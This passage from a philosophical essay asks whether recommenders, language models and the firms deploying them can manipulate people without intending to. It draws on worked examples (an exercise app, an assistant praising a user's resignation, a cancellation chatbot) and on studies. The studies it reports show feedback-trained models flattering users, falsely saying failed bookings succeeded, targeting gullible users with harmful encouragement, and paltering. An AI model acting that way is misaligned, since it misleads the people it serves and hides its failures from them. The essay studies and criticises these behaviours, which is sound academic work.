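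But their account relies on the idea of bypassing someone's judgement, which is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against accounts of this general type on the grounds that hardly any everyday tactics bypass deliberation completely. Someone who reads that her coach is disappointed can still consider whether she has time for a run. If bypassing only means influencing people in a way that isn't fully rational, then upbeat music in an exercise video may count as bypassing too.

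Pepp and her colleagues admit that if the concept can't be repaired, we may have to conclude that we don't know what we mean when we call machines manipulative. The encyclopedia cites their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines* for the view that technologies manipulate in a looser sense. In the Cardiff University post they make a stronger claim, that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

### Ballot papers, bad weather and puppies

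The sober man's case illustrates a more general objection, that if manipulation doesn't require intention, too many things will count as manipulation. The order of names on a ballot paper may win a few votes for the candidate at the top, and rain on election day may keep people at home. Both influence voters without helping them see which candidate is better, but it would be absurd to say that the rain manipulated them.

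If manipulation requires a purpose, the simple versions of these cases don't count. When officials draw lots to decide the order of names on a ballot, the effect on voters doesn't explain the order, and rain doesn't fall because it lowers turnout. The ballot order does count if a governing party puts its own candidates first because it knows this will help them, and that result seems right.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a parliament decided long ago to list candidates alphabetically on ballots because it was convenient. Since then, candidates called Abbott and Baker have won slightly more often than they otherwise would have, and as members of parliament they see no need for reform. The order now survives partly because of its effect, although Abbott and Baker may sincerely believe they are defending a tradition. Whether the order has acquired a function depends on how much that effect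 leads them to keep it, so there may be no sharp line between an accident and a purpose.

Puppies are a harder case for Klenk. Suppose that for generations people have preferred to keep and breed dogs with appealing faces. A puppy's face then looks the way it does partly because of its effect on people, and revealing reasons to them played no part. This seems to satisfy both of Klenk's conditions, but hardly anyone would seriously call the face manipulative.

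Klenk could reply that only agents can manipulate. His 2024 post describes manipulation as having the function of affecting "other agents", which suggests that the influencer is an agent too. But it isn't clear that a recommender is an agent in a sense that excludes a face. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk expresses a related doubt about his earlier argument that technology must be manipulative because it can't care about people's reasons. A stone doesn't care about anyone's reasons either, but we don't call it careless. Klenk says in a note that he is "not sure anymore" whether this inability makes technology manipulative or places it outside the class of things that can be manipulative or non-manipulative.

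He could also accept the result, as he accepts that many sales are manipulative, and say that puppies do no wrong. But the word "manipulative" would then be less informative. Klenk criticises a definition that Zachary Kenton and colleagues drew up in 2021. They made it broad because they held that a system is safer if its designers guard against more kinds of influence, though they conceded that it might be too broad. Klenk replies that such a definition can obscure what manipulation is and burden designers with too many requirements.

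### Almost manipulation

A more cautious description of the exercise app is "manipulation-like", a phrase from the philosopher Sven Nyholm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. With this phrase, one can say that the app's message affects users much as a guilt trip would, without saying that a program is guilt-tripping them. This keeps the ordinary connection between manipulation and blame.

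But we still have to decide what the influence must have in common with manipulation. If a similar effect is enough, the stranger at dinner exerts a manipulation-like influence on the sober man. To exclude the stranger, we would probably have to add that the influence isn't accidental, and we would then need the same account of functions that Klenk needs. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about which cases to call manipulation.

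The choice of word can matter in practice, because a law against manipulation may not cover influence that is only like it. Klenk distinguishes between judging a definition only by whether it covers every case of manipulation and nothing else, and also considering what will happen if people use it. Someone who judges only by fit may reasonably prefer Nyholm's caution, while someone drafting rules for apps may prefer a definition that includes the message about the coach, even if it stretches the everyday meaning. Klenk takes no position on how much the practical effects should count.

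### Manipulated without a manipulator

Klenk's 2022 chapter focuses on the person affected. In the film *Ex Machina*, the android Ava pretends to love the programmer Caleb so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk argues that we can know Caleb was manipulated without settling whether a machine can have a manipulator's intentions. Likewise, Othello's beliefs would be just as flawed if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

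Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch to show that not every causal connection is relevant. A kidnapped woman finds a piano in the cellar where her captors keep her and comes to love playing it. The kidnapping led to her love of the piano, but she could have come to love it in similar circumstances without any injustice, so Klenk doesn't count her love as manipulated.

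The injustice can occur without anyone committing it. Klenk refers to Miranda Fricker's work on women who could not adequately describe sexual harassment, partly because society had no shared concept for it. They were wronged, although nobody in particular was withholding the concept. Technology can contribute to injustice by making some beliefs and actions more likely than others. Klenk argues that if people are entitled to the truth, and a recommender leads some of them to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged, then those people have been manipulated.

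This explains how users can have a complaint before anyone has found a culprit. But the definition seems to include too much. Klenk mentions low underpasses that, according to the political theorist Langdon Winner, kept some groups of people from reaching the beach, and he concludes that the architecture manipulates them. It seems more accurate to say that it keeps them out, since it takes away an option and needn't affect how they think. By this definition, a robbery victim has also been manipulated, because an injustice explains why she hands over her purse. Most people would say that the robber coerced her.

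The definition is also hard to apply to the exercise app. In Othello's case, the injustice is Iago's manipulation itself. To show that the app's users are manipulated, we would have to find a right that the message violates. If that right is only the right not to be manipulated, we already need to know what manipulation is.

### What people would choose under better conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney judges an influence by its effects rather than its history. He calls a statement by an AI system manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. His characterisation applies whether or not the system has intentions.

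A good reason to settle for conditions that are only partly ideal is that a perfectly informed patient would know in advance whether he was going to survive an operation. If a program correctly tells a real patient that 90 per cent of patients survive, and he has the operation and dies, the program led him away from the choice he would have made with perfect information. It would be unreasonable to call that manipulation. But the conditions have to be better than the ones people are actually in, or whatever they choose would pass the test.

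The test gives different verdicts for different users of the exercise app. According to the test, the message about the coach doesn't manipulate a woman who would be glad of a push if she thought about it calmly, but it does manipulate a man who goes running on an injured knee because of it. For Klenk, what matters is why the program sent the message, which is the same for both users.

The two approaches also differ on honest mistakes like Mike's outdated crime figures, which aren't manipulation on Klenk's account. If a program had given Janice the same figures, and they had led her to cancel a trip she would have taken under better conditions, its statement would be manipulative by Tarsney's test. Conversely, a program that produced sound arguments purely because they won votes would not be manipulative by his test if the voters would still endorse their choice under better conditions.

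It would be harsh to hold people to such a standard, but Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to humans. He worries that people could use language models to deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale, and that future systems might do so for their own ends. Scale matters here. If one statement in a thousand misleads somebody, a person who gives advice ten times a day will mislead somebody three or four times a year, while a system that makes ten million statements a day will do so ten thousand times a day.

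Strict standards also make more sense for products than for people. A manufacturer may have to recall a toaster that catches fire even if its engineers did nothing wrong. Tarsney recommends "extreme transparency" requirements for AI-generated content, and defensive systems that add context to what an AI system has said. These safeguards fit the same approach because neither requires anyone to prove a bad intention.

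Tarsney avoids the objection about ballot papers and bad weather differently from Klenk, because his test covers only what AI systems say. A misleading statement would fail the test even if the system produced it by pure chance. Because the test is limited to statements, it doesn't directly cover a recommender, which may influence people just by choosing the next video. One could extend it by asking what people would choose to watch under better conditions. But almost any order of videos will lead somebody away from a better choice, so a test this strict would raise Klenk's worry about overburdened designers.

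### Purpose without blame

Even if an influence is no accident, there may be no one to blame for it. Hart thought that someone is to blame for carelessness only if they had both the ability and the opportunity to take care, and a program that counts how many users come back has neither. If such a program manipulates people, it isn't at fault, and users who feel wronged may not know whom to resent.

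In the Cardiff University post, Pepp and her colleagues regard the algorithm itself as the manipulator, but say that companies have to answer for it and must take suitable precautions before releasing it. Similarly, when a dog bites a visitor, its owner has to answer for the bite. But we don't usually say that the owner bit anyone, so it would take a further argument to show that a company whose algorithm manipulates people is itself a manipulator.

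Klenk accepts that there may be a responsibility gap if people can be manipulated without a manipulator. He replies that we can still question the inventors and deployers of a technology, just as doubts about a soldier's responsibility don't excuse his superiors. He also thinks we should mainly ask who is responsible for preventing future manipulation. That is useful advice for a company about to release an app, but it doesn't settle whether anyone wronged the users of an app already in use.

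Functions that come from selection widen this gap, because they can explain effects that nobody planned or foresaw. The exercise company may honestly say in the first month it had no idea what its reminders had turned into. It can no longer honestly say so in the second month if someone there has read the message about the disappointed coach, looked at the figures and left it running.

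## Can a language model be careless about reasons?

Suppose Nadia tells an AI assistant that she is exhausted, that her manager ignores her and that she is thinking of resigning. She mentions that her savings would last two months. The assistant replies that quitting would be a brave choice. She feels better, gives the answer a thumbs up and resigns.

The answer may well be true, and it may even help Nadia see that fear has kept her from quitting. But suppose the developer trained the assistant on users' approval, and people thinking of quitting like to hear that they are brave. To apply the indifference account, we have to ask whether the praise has a purpose, whether anything selected it over other ways of answering her, and whether the aim of revealing reasons explains that selection.

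A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it using ratings of its answers. A deployer adds written instructions, and many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. Any of these may help explain why Nadia got praise, and the answers to the three questions aren't the same for all of them.

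### Where the praise comes from

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of existing text. If people on internet forums often call it brave to quit a job, a pretrained model will tend to continue Nadia's story with the same praise. At this stage, the model hasn't been trained on anyone's reactions to its answers. Its training has the purpose of accurate prediction, but the praise doesn't have the purpose of influencing Nadia, because the model selects "brave" over other words only as a likely continuation.

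Klenk suggests that the indifference account can cover unwitting manipulation by systems that act as "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 term for programs that repeat patterns of language without meaning anything. But a system that only repeats patterns would not meet his purpose condition. If it produces the praise only because those words are likely, the praise affects Nadia by accident.

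Preference training, of which the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes this. The model produces several answers to the same message, and people rate them, or a second program predicts how people would rate them. Training then makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Suppose one early answer asks how Nadia would pay her rent in the third month, and another calls her brave. If users prefer praise, the model will give more of it, and the praise then acquires a function, as the exercise app's message about the disappointed coach did.

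That function is to win approval. Nadia's resignation is a side effect, unless the training also depended on whether users resigned. So the assistant may manipulate her into feeling pleased with herself but not, strictly speaking, into quitting.

Whether training selects an answer because of an aim to reveal reasons depends partly on why users approve of it. Someone comparing two pension schemes may like an answer because it makes the difference clear, and the developer may have chosen approval as a measure for that reason. But a training process that counts only approval would favour flattery just as strongly if flattery earned the same ratings. Such a process resembles Gorin's politician, who offers good arguments as long as they win votes.

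Klenk wrote in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text. This was already out of date, because researchers had used human rankings to train a language model, as the same article describes. Training on such rankings can reward an answer for its effect on the person ranking it.

The same words can have a different purpose under different instructions. A careers service might tell an assistant to help users weigh their decisions and to raise drawbacks they haven't mentioned. If the assistant then calls quitting a job brave and asks about the rent, the aim of revealing reasons helps explain its answer. A company that earns money from long conversations might instead tell the assistant to keep users talking, and the same answer could then serve that aim.

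In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) told models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial interests. This conflict of interest made unverified claims more frequent by 26.1 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

Whether the assistant manipulates Nadia could also depend on its reasoning in the conversation. Suppose it writes, before answering, that she already understands the financial risk but has overlooked how much fear is keeping her in the job. It then calls quitting brave to point this out. If that reasoning produces the answer, the aim of revealing a reason explains the answer, and the assistant doesn't manipulate her. It would manipulate her if it had reasoned only that she would like a warm answer. However, a model's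 written reasoning may have little to do with what produces its answer, and experiments on training for approval give reason to suspect this.

### What training on approval can produce

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on feedback much like Nadia's thumbs up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

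In some conversations, the simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use. In others, they wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool didn't work and they couldn't see the error. At first the model behaved well in nearly all the settings, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the habits and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Their example is "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The weather might be a real reason for Janice to stay at home, but the question let the model avoid admitting that the booking had failed.

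The researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2 per cent did, the model learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest. In one comparison, two users sent almost identical messages and differed only in the character traits the researchers gave them. They got different advice because different answers won their approval. The aim of revealing reasons can't explain the difference, since a harmful habit is no better for a gullible person than for an independent one.

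When the researchers let a model trained this way write its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people construct justifications for what they were already inclined to do. They also warn that the scratchpad may not show how the model arrives at its answers. So if the model in Nadia's case wrote that praise would help her see her reasons, that would be weak evidence that it praised her for that purpose.

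No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give feedback of this kind, which seems likely. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are far behind the ones people use now. The experiments show what behaviour approval can select for, but not how often current assistants behave this way.

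A milder case involved real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, within days of release because it made the model flatter users too much. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI hadn't set out to flatter anyone, but users' approval had influenced which answers the model gave.

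### Indifference to truth

Philosophers have said more about whether language models are indifferent to truth than about whether they are indifferent to reasons. Most start from Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which Klenk used as the model for his account of manipulation.

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that when programs like ChatGPT produce falsehoods, they are bullshitting, not lying or hallucinating. The paper distinguishes hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive the audience, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Frankfurt sometimes seems to mean the hard kind. In a passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", though not necessarily about the facts.

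The argument that language models produce soft bullshit relies on their inability to care about truth. Hicks and colleagues say that these programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth", and that people designed them to produce text that looks as if it could be true. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, says that a model doesn't care whether it gives the right capital of Canada because "There's nothing there to do the caring." But if nothing in a model could care, it isn't obvious that the model can be indifferent either.

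*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit*, a reply on a Springer Nature website, also questions whether Frankfurt's partly moral category applies to language models. According to Liang and colleagues, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu apply the term "bullshit" to models but define it by what the designers intended, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues disagree, and look instead at what a model's behaviour prioritises and how the model represents reality.

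They measure indifference to truth with a Bullshit Index. For each of a set of statements, they record p, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. They also record y, which is 1 if the model claims to a user that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q)).

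Here m₁ is the average of p for the statements the model claims are true, and m₀ is the average for those it claims are false. s is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The result, r, is the correlation between p and y.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it claims the reverse, r is about −0.99, but the index is still 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars keep track of the truth as carefully as honest people do. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims have nothing to do with its estimates. (The index is undefined for a model that says yes to everything, although such a model would be a fine example of indifference.)

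Liang and colleagues used the index to study assistants in a virtual shop. The shopper wants a certain feature, and the assistant has private information about the cheapest product. In each of 3,600 scenarios, this information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. The researchers compared Llama models before and after RLHF training for user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

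| The assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present before RLHF | Claimed it was present after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after the training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues think the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it. Even after the training, the model was more likely to claim that the product had the feature when this was true, so it was not completely indifferent.

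Indifference to reasons is different from indifference to truth. Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8 per cent after RLHF and became more harmful. A paltering answer lowered their measure of how well the shopper's choice turned out by 0.49 before the training and by 0.89 afterwards. A paltering assistant might praise a phone's screen without mentioning that the phone lacks the 5G the shopper asked for. Similarly, Nadia's assistant could truthfully tell her that many people are glad they left their jobs, and say nothing about her savings.

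The figures for paltering are less reliable than those in the table. Liang and colleagues used another language model to label the answers, and human labellers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, though the model matched the majority of them in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. In the study's two other sets of prompts, RLHF increased paltering by only 7.9 and 4.1 per cent.

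### Why isn't a stone careless?

Klenk came to doubt that an inability to care makes technology manipulative, because a stone can't care either and nobody calls it careless. Someone who is indifferent to a friend's illness could have cared about it. If a language model can't care about anything, calling it indifferent to Nadia's reasons seems no more informative than calling a stone indifferent to them.

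On the least demanding view, indifference requires only that the means of influence were selected for their effectiveness. This excludes a stone that trips a walker, because the stone isn't there to trip people, but includes a model's praise if training favoured it because users approved. The view is close to Klenk's 2024 definition, which doesn't require the influencer to have any attitude towards reasons.

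However, a jingle would also qualify if a company chose it because it sold more soap than twenty others. Most people would say the company, not the jingle, was indifferent to its customers' reasons. If the assistant is no different from the jingle, the training or the people who ran it may be indifferent, but the assistant is just the result.

The assistant differs from the jingle because its answers can vary with people's reasons. This suggests a more demanding reply, that indifference to reasons requires the ability to respond to them, which a stone lacks. The shop assistant had this ability in a simple form. A feature that a shopper has asked for is a reason to buy the product, and before RLHF the model's claims depended heavily on whether the product had that feature. After RLHF, they depended on it much less. Similarly, the model that encouraged gullible users in their harmful habits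 could still give appropriate advice to others.

Current models plausibly have the capacity in this sense. If Nadia writes that her savings would last two years instead of two months, a good assistant will usually take this into account when she asks about the risk. If it calls her brave in both cases because users like the word, it has failed to use that ability. So it is reasonable to call the assistant itself indifferent, and not just the process that trained it.

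But responding to reasons may require more than giving different answers when the reasons differ. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, but it doesn't recognise the cold as a reason to do so. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't recognise reasons either. He thinks moral responsibility requires agents whose thoughts mean something to them and who can treat their actions as their own. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees doesn't mean anything by it, and if the reading is wrong, it is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet thinks the output of language models likewise has meaning only because people interpret it.

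He also applies this to models that write out their reasoning. Such a model may produce several lines of argument and select the most consistent or most common one, but in his view it doesn't understand them as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects. It may assert in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either position as binding.

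Keshet's example of promises doesn't show that models can't respond to reasons, because people also argue for different conclusions on different occasions. If someone pointed out the conflict, a current model could probably explain when promises may be broken. Keshet would reply that the model was only simulating an explanation. So the disagreement is mainly about what counts as understanding a reason, and better answers from models wouldn't settle it.

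Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, so even if he is right, a language model might still manipulate people. The three-year-old who wails for a biscuit may manipulate his grandmother without being to blame for it, and the same could be true of a model. Keshet's conclusion would rule this out only if manipulation required the kind of agency that makes people responsible, and he doesn't try to show that it does.

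Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar view of models, but starts instead from Jürgen Habermas's theory that people who communicate make claims to truth, rightness and sincerity, and expect others to be able to challenge those claims. Monti thinks that models can't make such claims of their own, because they don't share a world with the people they talk to. But he also thinks models influence what people come to want, for ends other than mutual understanding. This is close to what Klenk means by indifference, although Monti doesn't consider models to be communicative agents.

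The third reply to the comparison with a stone concerns negligence, which also requires a duty to take care. Unlike a stone, a human careers adviser has this duty, and she would be negligent if she called Nadia brave without asking her how she would pay the rent. An assistant that does part of the adviser's work doesn't necessarily have the same duty. A ticket machine does part of a clerk's work, but the railway is responsible for making sure that it gives the right change.

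On Hart's view, someone is to blame for negligence only if they could have taken care. A current model may have something like this ability if it can check its draft answer for things that Nadia would want to know. But being able to check doesn't give it a duty to check, and it is hard to see how a model could owe Nadia anything unless it is the kind of agent that Keshet says it isn't. So current models plausibly meet the conditions for indifference, at least where their answers are selected by approval alone, but probably not those for negligence. This doesn't count against the indifference account, since Klenk doesn't require manipulators to be negligent.

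### Playing a supportive friend

Some philosophers take a much more generous view of models than Keshet does. In their 2026 draft *Mask or Mind*, Berger and Dung cite Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever as defending the view that some current models are full intentional agents. On this view, Nadia's assistant might really want her approval, and asking whether it cares about her reasons would be much like asking whether a person does.

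Berger and Dung focus on an intermediate view, that language models play roles. An actor who plays Hamlet doesn't share Hamlet's beliefs, and a model might similarly produce the words of a kind and supportive assistant without having any beliefs or wishes itself. Berger and Dung distinguish several versions of this view. Murray Shanahan and colleagues held in 2023 that models simulate characters, and that their behavior is role play "all the way down". Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026 that models learn to represent many characters in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects and shapes one of them, the assistant. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is also an agent behind the character. In a third version, models sometimes play roles and at other times act on their own beliefs and desires.

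These views matter for Nadia because the character may care about her reasons even if the training didn't aim to reveal them. Suppose the model plays a warm friend who sincerely believes that quitting is brave and wants her to see it. This character isn't indifferent to her reasons. But if training produced the character because users like warm friends, the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why Nadia is talking to a warm friend rather than a frank one. Similarly, a shop might hire a sincere enthusiast because enthusiasts sell more. He may not manipulate anyone, but the shop uses his sincerity to influence customers without caring whether he shows them any reasons.

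Berger and Dung contrast playing a character with realising it, which means actually having its mental states. They draw on David Chalmers's suggestion that a model realises a character if it never drops that character. On this view, there would be good reason to say that a model cares if it behaved like a caring friend in every situation, even when that meant losing approval. They also cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which models stayed in the role of the assistant during coding and writing tasks but tended to drift out of it in emotional or philosophical conversations. If Nadia's assistant does this, its concern for her may be less dependable in the emotional conversations where she most needs it.

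Some evidence also comes from activity inside models. According to Berger and Dung, Gilg (2026) found a pattern that seems to track how much a model likes a task. When the model plays the usual assistant, the pattern is strong for mathematics and weak for writing fraudulent emails, but it becomes strong for the fraudulent emails when the model plays an evil character. If the pattern represents a desire, it seems to be the character's desire and not the model's. Berger and Dung don't say whether models have minds. They think experiments can help settle the question, but that researchers must first say more precisely what each role-play view predicts.

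In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) thinks the search for an agent is a mistake. Drawing on Nietzsche, she argues that sentences with a subject and a verb lead people to assume that somebody must be performing the action. "The assistant praised Nadia" sounds like a report about someone, but in her view nothing in the machine corresponds to that someone. Her warning is useful, but it is compatible with the indifference account. One could say that training favoured praise because people approved of it, without suggesting that anyone inside the machine was trying to please Nadia.

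### Training for honest answers

Klenk worries that his account might count all generative AI as manipulative, which would be of little help to anyone trying to design it well. But developers don't train models only for approval, so if indifference depends on what explains a model's answers, it doesn't follow that all models are manipulative. It would follow if models counted as indifferent simply because they can't care.

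Developers ask for something quite different in their published rules. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments. The models may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant. OpenAI similarly says in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that an assistant is there to help users, not flatter them. Under Anthropic's rule, the assistant could still tell Nadia that quitting would be brave, but only if that were accurate and relevant to her decision.

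Training a model on a rule can change what it does, but publishing the rule alone doesn't. Suppose the people who rate answers follow Anthropic's rule and prefer an answer that asks Nadia about her rent, because the question raises something important that she may not have thought through. Training then makes such questions more likely because they reveal reasons. When the assistant later asks another user how long his savings will last, the aim of revealing reasons helps explain the question, even if the model, like a smoke alarm, has no aims of its own.

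Costa says the constitution relies more on values and judgement than on strict rules, and asks Claude to recognise those values as "genuinely its own". She objects that this treats a program like a person. But for the indifference account, it is enough that the values affect which answers Claude gives, and that they do so because those answers help people see their reasons. Claude doesn't need to have made the values its own.

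Safety training doesn't guarantee that a model reveals reasons. Williams and colleagues added examples from two safety datasets to their training data, but the model still encouraged harmful habits even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It scored better on some standard safety tests, which would have made the problem harder to notice. Their models were small and the rewards for harmful answers were strong, so better training may do more today. Still, a developer can't show that its model reveals reasons just by pointing to the rules or to good test results.

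When training rewards both honesty and approval, the important cases are those where the two conflict. Nadia would probably enjoy the conversation more if the assistant didn't mention her rent. If it mentions her rent anyway because training rewarded answers that bring up neglected costs, it isn't indifferent to her reasons in that answer. If it mentions such costs only to users who like frank advice, what it chooses to mention still depends on what users will approve of.

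Whether the assistant is manipulating Nadia can also change within one conversation. It may call her brave because people like to hear it, and then explain her notice period clearly because its training rewarded accurate explanations. On the indifference account, the praise is manipulative but the explanation is not.

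## Can those who build and deploy the model be the careless ones?

Tomas wants to cancel his weekly vegetable box because he is moving in with his mother, who grows her own. When he tries to cancel through the chat on the company's website, an assistant replies that the growers who packed his last box will be heartbroken to lose him and asks if he would like to think it over. Tomas feels bad about the growers and keeps the box for another three months.

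If something manipulated him, it could be the model that produced the sentence. It could also be the deployed system, which includes the company's instructions, the chat window and any program that chooses between instructions. Or it could be the company that sells the boxes or the developer that trained the model.

### A system can select what its model does not

Suppose the developer trained the model to help people weigh their choices, and the box company then writes twenty sets of instructions for it. One set tells the model to explain that customers can pause deliveries for free. Another tells it to mention the growers' feelings. A program tries each set on 500 customers who want to cancel and counts how many are still subscribers a month later. If 60 stay after hearing about the free pause and 95 stay after hearing about the growers' feelings, the program drops the instructions about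 the free pause.

The model is the same throughout and would have explained the free pause just as readily. Tomas reads about heartbroken growers because that message keeps customers, so the deployed system selects messages for their effectiveness even though the model alone does not. The same is true if the model drafts five replies and a second program sends the one most likely to keep the customer.

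Klenk distinguishes between people using a system manipulatively and the system itself functioning manipulatively. He discusses software that tests versions of a website and automatically installs the winner. Someone who switches it on may only want more sales and never look at the winning design, which may trap customers in their subscriptions. Klenk thinks this person may be acting manipulatively because she doesn't care how the design works. The system may also be functioning manipulatively, since both can be true at once.

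An organisation can also be indifferent to reasons even when nobody who works there is. Perhaps a copywriter wrote the message about the growers because she thinks customers don't realise how small the farms are. An analyst reported the retention figures accurately, and a manager approved the message that kept the most customers, as the company's procedure requires. The copywriter wanted to show customers a reason, but under that procedure the company would have replaced her message with any other that kept more of them.

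### Two ways for a company to be careless

On Klenk's account, a company manipulates its customers if it influences them on purpose and is indifferent to whether its messages help them see their reasons for staying or leaving. A company that takes too little care to find out whether its product manipulates people is negligent about manipulation, but it isn't necessarily manipulating anyone itself. Similarly, a school that hires a teacher without checking his references may be negligent about bullying without bullying anyone.

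Suppose the founder of the box company sincerely wants customers to hear about the free pause. She has an assistant built to tell them about it but never reads its conversations. If it guilt-trips people, she has been negligent about manipulation without being indifferent to their reasons. Another company might study its guilt trips and know exactly how they work. That company manipulates people knowingly, so its fault isn't a failure to check.

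A proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a program is manipulative if its designer "did not take sufficient care" to avoid manipulation. This describes negligence about manipulation, not indifference to reasons. It is also nearly circular as a definition, since the designer can't take this care until she knows which ways of interacting are manipulative.

We could respond that designers should take care to avoid influences we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately. But then we would be using the comparison with a human to identify which influences are manipulative, and the designer's lack of care only to judge whether she is at fault for them.

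Negligence about manipulation can turn into indifference to reasons. If the founder begins to suspect that the assistant is guilt-tripping customers but avoids reading the conversations because sales are good, her wish to inform customers no longer explains why the guilt trips continue.

### Four cancellation assistants

Tomas might get the same message from any of these assistants:

- **Any means.** The box company tells an ordinary model to keep customers by any means.
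- **Retention tuning.** The company's instructions say only to help with cancellations, but it has trained the model on past chats and rewarded those after which customers stayed.
- **Another firm's prompt.** A developer has trained the model to give honest advice. The box company, a separate firm, adds a prompt about the growers' feelings because that prompt keeps the most customers.
- **Careful testing.** The company trains and instructs the assistant to explain customers' options. It also updates the assistant using customers' ratings, and tests every update on thousands of simulated cancellations. Some real customers who are moving in with family like to hear that the growers will miss them, and their ratings teach the assistant to guilt-trip people in that situation. None of the simulated customers is moving in with family, so the tests miss it.

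The table gives the verdicts under the indifference account, assuming a thing can get its function from the effects for which some process selected it.

| Assistant | Does the model manipulate Tomas? | Does the deployed system? | Does an organisation? | Is an organisation negligent about manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any means | Not on the strength of its training alone | Yes | Yes, the box company | The company's fault is worse than negligence |
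| Retention tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company wanted retention however the assistant achieved it | Yes, if it took retention for a sign of good advice and didn't check |
| Another firm's prompt | No | Yes | The box company does, but the developer doesn't | The developer is, if it should have guarded against such prompts |
| Careful testing | Yes, in these replies | Yes | No | No, unless it had reason to suspect the guilt trips |

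Even if the company that ordered "any means" never chose guilt, it can't disown the model's use of it, just as someone who tells a debt collector to get the money however he likes can't disown the collector's methods. Given the same instruction, an honestly trained model might have told Tomas about the free pause, but the company still wouldn't have cared whether he got a helpful answer.

When a company trains an assistant to retain customers, whether the company is indifferent to their reasons depends on why it rewarded retention. A manager might think that people often cancel because they don't know they can pause, so a customer who stays has probably learned something useful. Retention would be a poor measure of good advice, and she might have realised this by reading a few chats, but she wouldn't be indifferent to customers' reasons. The assistant would still manipulate customers, because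 its training favoured whatever made them stay.

By contrast, a developer that supplies an honest model to other firms may know that some of its thousands of business customers will prompt the model to hold on to subscribers. Knowing this doesn't make the developer indifferent to Tomas's reasons, any more than a telephone company is indifferent to the reasons of people who get sales calls. But the developer may have been negligent if it could easily have trained the model to refuse such prompts and didn't.

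The verdict on the carefully tested system depends on the ratings having selected the guilt trip. If the message had been a stray error that no process favoured, it wouldn't have met Klenk's purpose condition.

On an intention-based account like Noggle's, perhaps none of the four assistants involves manipulation, since there may be no one who wanted Tomas to feel guiltier than he should.

### Agents without intentions

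In law, a company is negligent only if it had a duty to take care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable firm would have done. What a reasonable firm would do depends partly on whether it would have foreseen the harm. A company that ordered an assistant to use any means could easily have foreseen guilt trips, but one that tested carefully perhaps could not.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law use objective standards of this kind. They compare AI programs to agents who act for a principal, as employees act for an employer. An AI program has no intentions of its own, but they argue that the people and companies who use it should be responsible for the risks it creates.

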